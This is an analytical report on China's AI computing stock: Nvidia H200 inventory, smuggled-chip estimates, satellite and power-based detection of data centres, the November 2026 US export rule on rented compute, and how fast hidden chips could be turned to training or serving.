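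Those sales also suggest that Nvidia still owns most of the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, the chips would be worth more than $22 billion, nearly ten times what Nvidia sold in the quarter. An American official said in mid-July that only a very small quantity had shipped by then, and Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. If these are mostly the same chips, they are Nvidia's unsold inventory, and it would be wrong to count them as a Chinese reserve.

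Chinese companies can't run them all in Hong Kong, either. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need 750 megawatts. The city's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts in total, and the large new site meant to ease the shortage won't open until 2029.

Grunewald had forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 800,000 H100e, with an interval from 375,000 to 1.5 million. He expected about 60% to be legally imported H200s and 25% to be domestic Huawei chips. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that intermediaries had illegally ordered from factories abroad. The forecast excluded rented compute.

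His total may turn out to be about right because two errors partly offset each other. He expected 480,000 H100e from H200s, far more than the roughly 64,000 that Nvidia seems to have sold by late October. But his forecast also implied only 200,000 H100e from Huawei's domestic production, while Epoch AI later estimated 880,000. With the newer figures for both and his 120,000 for the rest, the total is about 1.06 million H100e, a third above his median.

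Huawei's output is uncertain. James reports that in a leaked transcript, which DeepSeek hasn't confirmed, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and received 16,000. Liang put Huawei's capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, half of Epoch AI's median estimate. If he was right and the mix of chip models was the same, China's compute gain in 2026 would fall to about 620,000 H100e. If Beijing then let in all the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, that gain would nearly double.

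## What satellite images, power use and inspections can find

The totals for China's compute don't show where the chips are. A running chip turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which the building has to remove, so a large stock in use leaves signs that outsiders can look for. How visible those signs are depends mostly on how many chips are at one site.

### Measuring a data centre from above

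Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Chinese sites often enclose the substation in its own building, but the cables coming out of it remain visible.

The cooling equipment gives the best clue to size. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and can now estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. It then works towards the number of chips:

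IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is what the computing equipment alone can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a good test of the model. The model calculates 210.5 megawatts of cooling from the building's seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit for the building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

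Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI finds that 80% of its figures for IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outdoor fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of chips.

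### Huawei's site at Horinger

The most detailed public study of a Chinese AI site covers Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site held about 81,000 H100 equivalents in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of IT power, and had cost about $6.4 billion.

Epoch AI followed the site building by building. Workers began clearing land in October 2023. In June 2025 a satellite image showed coloured streaks on the cooling fans of a finished building. Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so turning fans leave streaks. Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating, with about 19,000 H100e. In March 2026 water vapour above the towers suggested that it was still operating. By May the fans on a second building were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running in August. Epoch AI expects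 the site to reach 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

Horinger is small by American standards. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e. The world's largest site had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since that summer. In August 2026, Huawei's site therefore reached the size that the world's largest site had two years earlier.

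The study is better evidence that analysts can measure a known site than that they can find a secret one. Construction at Horinger began with an official ceremony, and Epoch AI also used company disclosures and a local government announcement. Epoch AI usually starts its search for new sites with news reports, company statements and existing databases. As of November 2026, it estimated that its list covered 45% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. It warns that the list is missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount.

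Even at Horinger, the images don't show what is in the racks. Epoch AI reduces the buildings' reported capacity to match a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. If Huawei had filled every rack, the three working buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e, or 26,000 more than at 76% occupancy. That difference equals the compute that prosecutors say smugglers diverted in all the court cases with usable numbers.

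### The power that 660,000 H100e would draw

Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e. Suppose that all of it is running:

1. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip with its share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the figure to about 1.5 kilowatts. A stock made up only of H100s would need about 980 megawatts.
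2. A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt on its own, the rating behind Tom's Hardware's conversion of SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts into chips. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 1.74 to cover the rest of a Blackwell rack and the network. Because a B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, that comes to 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, and a stock made up only of B200s would need about 460 megawatts.
3. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. That implies roughly 350,000 H100e of Blackwells and 310,000 of older chips, which together need about 700 megawatts.
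4. Cooling and other building systems can add 40% at peak, so the grid or an on-site power plant would have to supply nearly a gigawatt.

With the same mix of chips, Epoch AI's interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e corresponds to about 310 megawatts to 1.7 gigawatts of IT power.

A single site with all 660,000 H100e would have four times Horinger's IT power and more than half the compute of Colossus 2. Analysts would be very unlikely to miss it, although they might not know whose chips were inside.

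Compute built from Huawei's chips is easier to see than the same amount built from smuggled Nvidia chips, because it uses more power. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while an American site in Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* supports 88,000 H100e on 82 megawatts, or 0.9 kilowatts each. This difference also means that a state could hide a reserve inside a known building. If Horinger's 170 megawatts powered Nvidia B200s instead of Huawei Ascends, the site would hold about 240,000 H100e, three times Epoch AI's estimate, and would look much the same from above.

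### One large site or many small ones

Splitting the stock among smaller sites makes it harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of computing become fainter at smaller data centres. The table applies the paper's findings to 660,000 H100e, using its rough figure of 1 kilowatt each.

| H100e per site | Sites needed | Power per site | What shows from outside | If nobody tries to hide it |
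|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 7 | 100 MW | large cooling plant | readily detectable |
| 10,000 | 66 | 10 MW | cooling towers on an unusually small building | mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 660 | 1 MW | chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 6,600 | 0.1 MW | a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | no distinctive sign |

The 10-megawatt line reflects the economics of cooling. Large water-cooled plants are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and in the United States they mostly serve very large buildings. About 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it looks out of place, whereas a chiller on a building that holds 1,000 H100e does not.

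Koopmanschap and Barten also cite researcher Joshua Clymer's test of an automatic classifier for satellite images of buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this one analysis. A classifier with a high hit rate can also still raise many false alarms, which matter when someone searches a whole country. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million large buildings, analysts would have a thousand false alarms to check.

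Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though they consider this too low, partly because it missed Chinese facilities. An observer could miss the 66 sites in the table among them without knowing what each one was for.

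Observers are still much more likely to find at least one site than to find them all. If each of the 66 sites independently has a 5% chance of discovery, the probability of finding at least one is 97% (1 − 0.95⁶⁶). On average, though, observers would find only three or four sites, with about 5% of the chips. That would prove that a hidden stock existed, but its size would remain almost as uncertain as before unless the sites' records or suppliers led to the others.

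These figures assume that nobody disguises the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide. They don't estimate the probability of finding one. Intelligence agencies can combine images with informants and intercepted messages, so their chances are presumably better than public research suggests, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

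A state could keep a site off the grid by powering it with a nuclear reactor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for well over 100,000 H100s. A reactor would keep the site's suspicious power use out of utility records, but the site would still have to release its heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers releasing it into the sea, but says it is unclear whether undersea sites could reach the scale that frontier training needs.

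Hiding compute also gets easier over time, because chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. A site that stays just under 10 megawatts could hold 10,000 H100e today and about 26,000 after two years of buying the newest chips. China can make these gains only if it keeps getting the newest chips, since Huawei's Ascends are far less efficient.

### Chips in storage

Chips in storage draw no power and give off no heat, so none of the methods described so far can detect them. The same is true of unassembled dies and high-bandwidth memory. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong became public only when two people told Reuters about them.

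An empty data centre is easier to spot than the chips that will go into it. A state that wants to use a stored reserve quickly needs buildings, substations and cooling already in place, and Epoch AI's methods can detect these if they are large. But spare capacity doesn't always mean that a state has a reserve. About a quarter of Horinger's reported capacity is empty. Huawei may be keeping room for a reserve, or it may be unable to make chips fast enough. The second is more likely because Huawei is short of memory.

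### Inspections and meters

Unlike a satellite, an inspector can open a server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking data centres for hidden rooms by comparing the buildings with their plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in nuclear inspections. The study also recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards and protecting whistleblowers, because both methods can still work when an owner spreads chips over many small sites.

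Known inspections have a poor record. Commerce Department officials who visited a warehouse in the Super Micro case allegedly saw dummy servers, and Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's checks. A timed calculation on each machine would expose a dummy. Low electricity use at the warehouse might not have raised suspicion, because the buyer claimed to be storing the servers rather than running them.

Power meters can reveal more at a site whose owner has agreed to them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that, within a day, a meter outside the chips detects most training runs disguised as inference. The best disguise escaped detection about one time in seven and required 93% more compute. The method can't help with undeclared sites.

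*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its scheme requires special hardware in the data centres, so the host has to agree to it. China has made no such agreement with the United States, so for now American inspectors work mostly in third countries, and only where the host government and the owner let them in.

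Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, have proposed a treaty under which states would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A colleague argues in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the proposal doesn't deal adequately with training spread over scattered clusters.

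### Location checks, trackers and Malaysia's disclosure duty

A chip could also report where it is. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable from the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in China.

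The location check can prove where a chip is only if the chip responds. A chip that doesn't respond could be in China, in a warehouse or behind a firewall, but if thousands of chips sold to one buyer didn't respond for a long time, investigators would know where to look. Older chips without suitable security features couldn't be checked, and the holders of chips already in China would have no reason to take part.

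Bills in the US Congress would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the best known, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025.

The US government has hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to detect diversion, according to The Tech Portal. A tracker can follow a server past the first sale without the buyer's cooperation, but officials learn nothing from it about shipments that don't carry one. Putting trackers in randomly chosen shipments would let officials estimate how often chips are diverted, but officials probably chose shipments they already suspected.

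Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, its trade minister said in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The two figures are more useful together, because officials can check whether a company uses enough power to run the chips it imported. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, for example, would need about 75 megawatts if they were H100s and 87 if they were B200s. A company that reported importing that many chips but used too little power to run them would have to explain where they were. It could say they were in storage, so officials would still have to inspect the site.

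### The American rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes sellers and data centres collect information about who uses the chips. Earlier controls mostly applied to the hardware itself. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around those controls by renting chips in third countries.

Its main provision applies anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

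TPP is the regulators' own measure. It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation:

1. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.
2. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that TechCrunch reported.
3. A B200 is 2.5 times as powerful, so about 300 of them reach the threshold. They fit into little more than four 72-chip racks.

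Such a site needs about a megawatt with H100s and half that with B200s. The rule therefore covers sites far too small for satellites to pick out reliably.

Customers can't stay under the threshold just by splitting an order, because the limit applies to linked data centres as a whole. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) defines these as separate sites whose network connections let them work as a single pool. Unlinked sites count separately, but Chinese companies would need nearly 1,400 of them to stay under the threshold while renting all of the roughly 1 million H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to remote access.

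The duty also applies when a customer from another country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies them to one. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after receiving the chips needs permission at that point. Operators that already rented a "significant volume" of compute to such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", though the 12 million threshold is the obvious guess.

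Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. Legal commentaries differ on what happens if the data centre refuses to answer. A&O Shearman and National Law Review describe a refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Holland & Knight reads the rule more strictly, saying that a refusal creates a presumption that the exporter knows of the forbidden use.

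A separate provision requires a licence to export chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt only if the exporter reports each month who took part in the sale, who ultimately owns those parties, where the chips went, and their model and quantity. The exemption covers only this provision. Oracle, for example, could receive chips in Malaysia without a country licence, but the worldwide provision would still apply if it used them to serve ByteDance.

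The worldwide provision has its own exemption for systems that only recommend products or content, such as a shop's suggestions or a social media feed. According to A&O Shearman, systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify. The exemption relies largely on the operator's word, because the same chips could recommend videos and later train a language model. A power meter of the kind described above might detect the difference, but none of the law firms mentions a duty to install one.

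### What the rule reveals and what stays unseen

If companies comply, the rule should give American officials more information about rented compute than any earlier measure. Licence applications will show who wants to rent compute and how much, and the monthly reports will show where American companies put their chips in the five countries. Officials could compare those reports with customs records to look for missing chips.

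The rule may also reveal past rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security maintains that an older control already required a licence whenever a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. Holland & Knight reports that the bureau wants companies that broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. Many had evidently read the control more narrowly. Disclosures from the companies that rent out the most compute would let officials replace some of the guesswork in estimates such as ChinaTalk's, but the public would benefit only if the government published totals.

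The rule reveals little about the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China, because it doesn't require anyone there to report smuggled chips, Huawei's output or stored parts. Outside China, the checks depend on truthful answers, and smugglers have already given false names and end users when sellers asked. The main penalty for a data centre operator that doesn't answer is the loss of future American chips, which matters little if it already has all the chips it needs.

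Buyers also had time to react. A week before the rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in foreign data centres, according to The Tech Portal. Such contracts are less useful to these companies than chips bought before a ban would be, because the data centre operators still need licences to keep serving them.

The Tech Portal, citing Gizmodo, reports that Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access and argued that they would backfire on the United States. Nvidia presumably means that Chinese customers would turn to Chinese chips and it would lose sales to a growing rival. The argument has some merit in the long run, because steady orders would help Huawei improve its hardware and software. In the near term, Huawei can't replace much of the rented compute, because a shortage of memory, not of demand, limits its output.

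The law firm Holland & Knight calls the new compliance burden significant because chip designers, factories, exporters and cloud companies must all investigate who owns their customers. The rule also causes disruption in countries that have nothing to do with Chinese rentals. For instance, chip designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" under its restrictions on chip factories and need separate approval. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change such details.

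Before the rule came out, ChinaTalk argued that without customer checks the American government can't know how China uses rented compute or how companies get around the existing controls, and that this knowledge would be worth having even if Washington didn't mean to obstruct anyone. That is a good answer to the complaint about paperwork, but it supports a reporting requirement better than a licence requirement. A Chinese company that only had to identify itself would lose little by telling the truth, but one that expects a refusal has a reason to rent through a front company, which would make its compute harder to count than before the rule.

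## How quickly a hidden stock could be turned into training or deployment

A state could surprise outsiders by suddenly increasing its AI work. It could switch on chips it has kept in storage, gather scattered chips under one project, or move chips from serving users to training. How long this takes depends largely on the available buildings, cables and engineers, and on who owns the chips.

### Three routes to a surprise

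Stored chips add the most compute because they were idle before. They need a building with electricity, cooling and network cables, and a state that has to build one first can't act quickly. At Huawei's Horinger site, 20 months passed between the clearing of the land and the first satellite image of running fans. Finished buildings can be filled faster. Between March and August 2026, the site went from one working building to three and gained about 60,000 H100e, or 12,000 a month. At that pace, a single site would reach 100,000 H100e in about eight months. Huawei was short of chips, so an owner with a large stockpile could probably go faster. Unassembled parts take longer to use because a packaging plant has to turn them into chips first.

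Pooling scattered chips doesn't change the national total, so even a perfect count would give no warning of it. ChinaTalk estimates that about 128,000 H100e are used for training, spread over some 20 large developers and state-linked organisations. Each training cluster runs at full load for about four months a year, then stands idle or serves users. If the government used all these clusters for one project for a few months, China would have a far larger training run than any single developer could manage.

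Moving chips from serving to training makes the service worse for users. By the same estimate, Chinese operators have 431,000 H100e installed for serving and use 237,000 on average. If they moved a third of the installed chips, about 144,000 H100e, to training, the rest would have to run at an average of 83% of capacity around the clock. Users would notice slow answers or refused requests during busy hours.

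Moving China's H20s from serving models to training them would also lose a lot of serving capacity and add little training capacity, because the chips are much better at serving than at the arithmetic that training requires.

Some training work suits serving chips. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Writing the attempts, called rollouts, is the same work as answering users. According to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then combines them into one. A developer that does more of its training by reinforcement learning has more use for H20s and for chips in small data centres.

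### How much training a stock could do

The amount of training a stock can do follows from a simple product:

training operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's top speed that the training run actually uses. Take Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China:

1. An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits, so 660,000 H100e perform about 6.5 × 10²⁰.
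2. At 35% utilisation, that falls to 2.3 × 10²⁰.
3. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, which gives about 2 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is about four times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimated in 2025 for Grok 4, from the American developer xAI. But reaching that total would require using every smuggled chip in China on one model. A single cluster of 100,000 H100e is much more likely and would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or three-fifths of the Grok 4 estimate.

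The closest known equivalent to such a cluster is in Malaysia, where companies are installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. This is according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study by Unemployment Labs, a small American research group.

| Chips running for 100 days | H100e | Training operations |
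|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Blackwells in Malaysia | 90,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| one large cluster | 100,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| all training chips in ChinaTalk's estimate | 128,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| smuggled compute, Epoch AI's lower limit | 290,000 | 8.7 × 10²⁶ |
| smuggled compute, Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| smuggled compute, Epoch AI's upper limit | 1.6 million | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

An owner with fewer chips can also run them longer. A cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents would match the compute used to train Grok 4 in 167 days. Developers rarely let a training run last much longer than that, because better methods and chips make the plan outdated before the run ends.

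The figures in the table may be too low for a developer that trains at 8 bits, where an H100 is twice as fast. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for its V3 model at 8 bits. The figures are too high for anyone who can't keep a large cluster at 35% utilization.

### How many months a miscount is worth

An observer who undercounts a rival's chips expects the rival to reach a given level of compute later than it will. If the stock grows by a constant factor each year, the error is easy to express in time:

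months gained = 12 × ln(true stock ÷ believed stock) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula asks how long the believed stock would take to grow into the true one.

Suppose an observer has counted only the chips that China bought legally or made itself. Epoch AI puts the alleged smuggling cases, nearly 300,000 H100e, at about a quarter of that compute, so the counted stock is about 1.2 million H100e. If another 660,000 are hidden, the true stock is 1.86 million, or 1.55 times the observer's count. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, close to Epoch AI's figure for the whole world, the hidden chips are equal to about six months of growth.

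| Hidden stock, H100e | Months gained at 2.5-fold growth | Months gained at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 660,000 | 6 | 13 |
| 1.6 million | 11 | 25 |

China's computing capacity may grow at a different rate from the world's. The government's figures for the first half of 2026 imply growth of about 2.3 times a year, which hardly changes the result. But if China held about 2 million H100e at home at the end of 2025 and gained roughly another million in 2026, its capacity grew only about 1.5-fold, and the same hidden chips would save more than a year. Export controls therefore increase the time a hidden stock saves, because its owner would need longer to get the same chips openly.

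A hidden reserve loses value quickly if it doesn't grow. If the counted stock rises 2.5-fold in a year to 3 million H100 equivalents while the hidden stock stays at 660,000, the hidden chips then add only as much compute as the counted stock would gain in less than three months of further growth at that rate.

All of this measures compute and holds only if the owner can use the chips together. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than how much compute a country can concentrate for one developer. A single cluster is better compared with the growth of the largest clusters, and by Epoch AI's count the record size doubles every seven months. If Horinger held Nvidia's B200s instead of Huawei's chips, the same power supply would support about three times the compute Epoch AI estimates for the site. At that growth rate, an observer who was wrong about which chips the site held would be off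 by 11 months, as much as one who had missed 1.6 million H100e scattered across the country.

### What slows down a large training run

In an ordinary training run, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results, update the model and start on the next batch. No chip can go on until the slowest has finished, so mixing chips of different speeds slows the faster ones. Suppose a developer gives equal shares of the work to 50,000 H100s and 50,000 A100s, which are about a third as fast. The cluster has a nominal capacity of 66,000 H100e, but every chip proceeds at the pace of an A100, so the cluster does the work of only 32,000 H100s. The developer would do better to leave the A100s out. Engineers can give the slower chips smaller shares, but this takes extra software, and every chip still needs enough memory for its part of the model.

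About half of the compute in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate comes from Blackwells and the rest from older chips. A sensible owner would train on the Blackwells and use the older chips for serving and experiments. ChinaTalk similarly thinks China needs its H800s and smuggled Blackwells for training, and may be short of them even if it has plenty of compute for inference.

The links between chips matter as much as the chips. DeepSeek's V4 models consist of many parts called experts, only a few of which work on each token, so chips constantly send tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert. *DeepSeek-V4* works out how fast the links must be for this traffic not to hold up the arithmetic:

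chip speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

An H100 at its full 8-bit speed would need about 320 gigabytes per second to meet this condition, and a thousand of them would need 320 terabytes per second. Chips can exchange data at that rate within one data centre but not between distant cities.

A developer with several sites can instead keep a complete copy of the model at each one and exchange only the adjustments. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange is about 3.2 terabytes, which takes 32 seconds over a connection that carries 100 gigabytes per second. Exchanging after every batch would slow training badly, while exchanging once an hour would take up less than 1% of the time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model learns less from each operation. CSIS mentions reports that China already trains models across several data centres,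 but thinks the approach needs breakthroughs in methods for adjusting the model without sites waiting for each other.

DeepSeek has reduced the problem of slow links between chips within a data centre. Its program transfers one group of tokens while the chips are still processing the previous group, and the company found that this made slower links workable. In its tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the program ran inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good ordinary program. The method helps most on hardware with weak links, such as the H800.

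Power is a smaller obstacle for one cluster than for the whole stock. At the rates given earlier, 100,000 H100e need about 150 megawatts as H100s or 70 as B200s, both less than Horinger already uses. CSIS suggests that China could put large clusters at aluminium smelters or near the Three Gorges dam, where the supply already exists and heavy power use attracts little attention. That would save years of grid work, but a smelter hall lacks a data centre's cooling.

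Owners of smuggled chips must also repair them without Nvidia, which argues that large installations are likely to fail without its help. Suppose 5% of chips break each year. A cluster of 100,000 would then lose about 14 a day, and each failure could stop the run until engineers find the fault and restart from the last saved copy. Over 100 days it would lose about 1,400 chips, so a state with a stockpile would have plenty of spares. The delay comes from finding faults in unfamiliar racks, switches and cooling systems. If this cut utilisation from 35% to 25%, a 100-day run would take 140 days. The delay would matter, but the chips would still be useful, contrary to what Nvidia suggests.

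Singh reports that large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for most of their training. A stock of Huawei chips would therefore be less useful to them at short notice than its H100e figure suggests, because their engineers would have to rewrite and retest their programs. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends shows how long this can take, and the company now plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for its V5 model in 2027. However, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the parameters Meituan released.

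The last obstacle is that the chips belong to rival companies, local governments, universities and dealers, some of which would rather not tell anyone what they have. China has the institutions to override these owners. In 2023 the Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission, whose head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads the group that directs funding for the chip industry. CSIS expects Beijing to assemble clusters of 100,000 or more chips so that at least one Chinese developer can keep up with American developers.

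By the end of 2026, there was little sign that the Chinese government was concentrating chips for one giant training run. The H200s that reached China went to several internet companies instead of one developer, and DeepSeek reportedly got less than a tenth of the Huawei chips it had wanted. A government planning such a run would presumably have sent more of the chips to a single developer.

### Idle data centres

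The largest reserve may be chips that are already counted but idle. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, which would leave about 2.2 million of the 2.8 million H100e in its total idle. That is more than Epoch AI's upper limit for smuggled compute. But the assumption is rough, and changing it by one percentage point moves ChinaTalk's total by about 186,000 H100e.

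A Chinese state research institute found uneven loads at AI data centres, and the government wants to make unused capacity available to others. In 2022 it launched a National Unified Computing Power Network to pool compute across the country like electricity. According to CSIS, the target was more than 300 exaflops by 2025. At the end of 2025, 96 exaflops were available for central dispatch. If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 97,000 H100e.

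Such a network can pass small jobs to whichever data centre has room. It can't easily combine the centres into one training cluster, because the links between them are slow, their chips differ, and many of the idle chips are probably not the kind developers want for training.

Idle data centres could matter more for their buildings than for their chips, because a site with power, cooling and empty racks removes the slowest step in switching on stored chips. The unused quarter of Horinger's capacity, roughly 50 megawatts, could run Blackwell chips equivalent to about 75,000 H100s. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved dozens of data centres for Nvidia chips that the developers may never have received. Where such sites have been built, a shipment of chips could be running within months.

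### Why deployment is easier

Most of these obstacles don't apply to running a finished model. A copy of the model fits on one server or a few, and the copies don't need to exchange data. The largest version of DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and stores most of them at four bits, so it takes up about 0.8 terabytes and fits on a server with eight H200s, which has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. H20 servers in Shanghai and Ascend servers in Inner Mongolia can serve the same model to different users, each at their own speed. If a chip breaks, its server drops out and the others keep running.

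For deployment, the owner can also spread the chips over small sites, which satellites are likely to miss, and use each server as soon as it is ready. A deployment does a tenth of its work once a tenth of its chips are installed, whereas a training run produces little of value until it ends.

If all 660,000 smuggled H100e were available for serving and busy 55% of the time, they would add the equivalent of 363,000 H100e running constantly. That is one and a half times the compute that ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese AI services use. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, the smuggled chips would process about 7 trillion tokens a day, enough for some 2,500 customers who each use a trillion tokens a year. OpenAI had about 200 customers of that size in 2025.

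New software can add as much computing capacity as a shipment of chips, and an observer who tracked only chips would miss it. When working with a million tokens of text, the large version of DeepSeek's V4 needs only 27% of the arithmetic per token that the company's previous model needed, and a tenth of the memory for keeping track of the text. A data centre that switched from the previous model to V4 could therefore immediately do more than three times as much work on very long tasks.

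Deployment still needs a good enough model and enough useful tasks. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers already publish good enough models. In a crisis, the first surprise would therefore likely be extra serving capacity, and a new model trained on hidden chips would come months later.

### What DeepSeek has said about its chips

Trained models provide evidence of the chips used to make them, and outsiders know most about DeepSeek's chips. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million chip-hours of training for V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That total excludes earlier research and test runs, which many accounts of the "$6 million model" did not mention.

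The training formula offers a check on the chip-hours:

1. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. The main part of the training took 2.664 million chip-hours. At the H800's full 16-bit speed, that is enough time for 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations.
3. DeepSeek therefore needed a utilisation of 35%, the same rate that Unemployment Labs assumes for recent Chinese models.

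The stated hours are thus quite possible. Some readers doubted them because Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes, took 30.84 million hours on better chips. That is 11 times as many hours as V3, but Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters for every token, since it uses all 405 billion. If ChinaTalk is right to raise DeepSeek's figure by half, V3's utilisation was only 23%, which is also possible. This check can't show which figure is right, but neither requires a secret cluster to explain V3.

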